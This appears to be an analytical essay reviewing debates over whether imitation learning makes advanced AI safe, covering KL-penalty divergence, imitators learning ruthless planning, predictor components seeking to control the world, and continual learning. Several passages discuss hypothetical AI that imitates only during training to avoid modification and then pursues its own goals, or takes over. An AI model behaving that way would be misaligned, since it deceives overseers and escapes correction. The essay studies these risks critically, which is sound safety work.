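To keep a fine-tuned system close to its base model, developers commonly add a penalty during reinforcement learning for diverging from that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty won't reliably control an advanced system if the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. If the person never does X, a system that always does X diverges infinitely from her. But if an imperfect imitator gives X a probability of 1%, the same system diverges from the imitator by only ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats. The reward for X can outweigh a penalty that small, so a 1% error that looked acceptable in the imitator can lead to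 a system that always does X.

Their proof concerns an idealized predictor. They think present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their experiment on a language model suggests the result matters in practice. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Like the cautious imitator, a system following this rule holds back wherever the person might not have acted.

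Supporters of the strategy have two replies to the problem of latent capability. One is to keep the system in the setting it was trained for, by fixing the temperature, restricting the prompts and keeping the parameters secret. This is coherent but demanding, because the developer must prevent anyone from altering or stealing the system. Restricting the prompts also makes a language model much less useful, since customers constantly supply prompts that nobody anticipated.

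The other reply is that a person misusing a tool is different from a tool acting by itself. This distinction is central to Cohen and Hutter's answer to an argument that Yudkowsky made on Twitter in January 2023, three months before his post on predictors. Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must itself contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter respond that the component with this ability needs to be given a goal, a set of available actions and a description of what those actions do. It might then work out which emails to send and which payments to make to manufacture computers, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. The imitator uses the component to predict a person's next word, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that it would carry out the plan.

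This is a good answer to the claim that an imitator would act against people unprompted. But it doesn't rule out the ability to do so, and someone else could connect the component to a real email account. A developer who gives this reply no longer claims that imitation limits what the system can do, only that it limits what the system does when no one interferes.

Latent capability also matters when nobody interferes. A K of 0.01 allows the imitator to depart from human behavior in up to 1% of episodes, but doesn't limit what it does in them. The worst case is something like a person behaving very badly if the imitator has only human abilities, and is more dangerous if its abilities are much greater.

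### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries about how an imitator is likely to depart from human behavior. People plan, so a good imitator will probably learn some kind of planning, but it won't learn exactly the human kind. A person might plan only a few weeks ahead or stop caring about more money after a certain point. The imitator might learn to plan without these limits and pursue some goal far more single-mindedly than any person would. Krueger adds that such mistakes may be harmless, and that developers might be able to choose a type of model that can't plan in this way. He says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

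He and Cohen argued about this under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen's answer is that human data would quickly rule out the hypothesis of a ruthless planner, because people don't behave like one. Human mistakes may push a predictor to surpass people, but they are also evidence that it is predicting people. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of forgetting an obvious step if she plans as people do, and a 0.1% chance if she plans perfectly. Seeing one such lapse multiplies the odds of human planning over perfect planning by 200, and seeing two multiplies them by 40,000.

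Krueger called this "a very good argument" but pointed out that neural networks don't evaluate all the hypotheses at once. They often seem to learn a general idea in a sudden step and its exceptions later. A network might therefore go through a period of planning before it learns to plan "like a human, warts and all". That would be dangerous in a system that acts while it learns. It seems less dangerous in a network that learns from recorded text, because nobody needs to use its outputs until training is over. The developer would still have to know that the period had ended.

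Cohen and Hutter also reply to arguments that a goal-directed part could arise inside the predictor and take over. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about next. The part that makes these decisions aims at accuracy, and controlling the world would help it predict the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation. It has no reason to adopt a model in which they also affect the outside world, because that model is more complicated and explains its experience no better.

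Another argument is that this part of the network imitates people during training only so that training will leave it unchanged, and then pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training it would only approve the human-like output that the rest of the network produced. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace this part with something simpler. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Both answers are plausible, but they are arguments about what training should favor, and no experiment supports either.

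### When exact imitation is impossible

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine often can't copy a person exactly, which leaves it unclear what imitation means. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. It matches the person 5% of the time if it always fails, and never if it stacks the blocks slowly. By this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time, though everyone would prefer that the robot stack the blocks slowly.

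Using KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. KL(human, robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can't stack the blocks in three seconds. In the other direction, KL(robot, human), a robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, and a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly scores infinity.

Cohen replies that an imitator will learn whatever human behavior it can, and that wanting it simply to solve the task is "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is fair where the imitator can copy the person, but Christiano's point is about the cases where it can't. A language model can write any token, so it never literally faces the robot's problem, but it faces a similar one when a person has thought for an hour before writing the next sentence. The model can't reproduce that hour of thought in a single step, and its training doesn't determine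 what a good substitute would be.

Good imitators may also take a long time to build. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* recalls Yudkowsky's view that perfect imitation would require a great deal of resources. The commenter adds that an imitator has to use resources to model people's biases, lapses and irrelevant memories, because it can't tell which details are safe to leave out. A system that learns by reinforcement can ignore whatever doesn't help it reach its goal. Such a system could therefore become dangerous before anyone builds an imitator good enough to guard against it.

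Cohen answers that the imitator has to model people only in the situations they will face, and that a system capable of taking over the world would also have to understand people's strategic thinking. He concedes that for tasks such as chess, reaching human ability by reinforcement learning is much easier than modeling a human. Chess engines surpassed every human about 15 years before Maia could predict half of an ordinary player's moves, which supports his concession.

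### Text that people didn't write

Everything so far assumes that the system learned from people. In their 2023 work on conditioning predictive models, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a predictor might come to predict what an AI would write. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a model trained on it will continue a passage as the more likely kind of author, human or AI, would.

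Cohen and Hutter discuss a related scenario from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator decides that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligent AI and acts accordingly. They answer that a human author of such a tale can write that the AI takes over the world but can't write a plan that would work, and that a system imitating her won't write one either.

That answer fails if the author really is an AI with superhuman abilities, like Stockfish in chess. The remedy is to control where the data come from, as Cohen's plan does by recording people in a house. Developers can't be sure who wrote the text they collect from the web, but recordings from a house would be a tiny fraction of the text that language models now learn from.

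### Learning over months

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agrees that imitation is fairly safe but thinks it will never be enough for superintelligence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that systems trained by imitation aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. In a footnote, he rejects Yudkowsky's post on predictors as too pessimistic. But he thinks that such systems can't get far beyond the knowledge in their training data, and that developers who want superintelligence will therefore turn to systems that pursue goals by any means available.

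Byrnes explains the limit in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). Suppose developers train a language model's network to imitate another program as it learns an Atari game over a million rounds of practice, then freeze the network. He expects that the frozen network could copy how the program plays at a given stage, but not how it improves. Learning changes the program's parameters a million times, and the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect without changing its own. Similarly, he thinks a model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a new subject.

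Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about a model that is trained on text containing no linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what it read, because each concept depends on several others, and the model has to make sense of them all again within a fixed number of layers for every token it writes. A human student would gradually find the basic concepts easy.

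Critics in the comments reply that the model can write notes to itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation for later steps to use quickly, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write better notes. Byrnes answers that the notes are just another textbook. One participant finds his argument convincing, while another thinks larger models may well overcome the problem. Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement rests mainly on intuitions about how much a network can do in one step.

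The strategy has a problem whether or not Byrnes is right. If he is right, pure imitation does limit capability, though for a reason unrelated to errors. Developers would then want to add another way of learning, and the case for safety wouldn't cover what the system learned that way. If he is wrong, a faithful imitator would study and discover things as people do, and a commenter under the February post expects that perfect imitators would go far beyond their training data. After the equivalent of a few centuries of work, such a system might be able to do many things no person has ever done.

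### What a developer would have to show

A developer who claimed that a system was safe because it imitates people would need evidence for each of the following:

- People wrote the training data, without AI help, in situations like those in which the system will work.
- People in those situations really never do the dangerous thing, even when many of them work together at high speed.
- The system's divergence from human behavior is small enough over its whole period of use, or it asks a person whenever it is unsure. A low average loss on test data isn't enough.
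- Nobody can change the prompt format, the temperature or the parameters.
- If the system does depart from human behavior, its latent capabilities aren't great enough to make that catastrophic. The four tests could provide evidence of this, but only for the methods that the evaluator tried.

The chess predictors come closest to meeting the conditions. Lichess removes most players who use engines, the setting is narrow, and a departure from human play harms nobody. But the standard Maia bots fail the fourth condition, because they don't sample their moves at temperature 1.

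The leading language models of 2026 don't meet any of these conditions. Customers write their own prompts, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described all leading models in 2024 as trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a predictive base model. How much of their ability comes from imitation is in dispute. Byrnes attributes nearly all of it to the prediction stage, citing the work by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du among other evidence, but a commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share of training since those experiments. Even if Byrnes is right, that wouldn't restore the guarantee, because it depends on how closely a system's behavior matches a person's, not on how the system acquired its skills.
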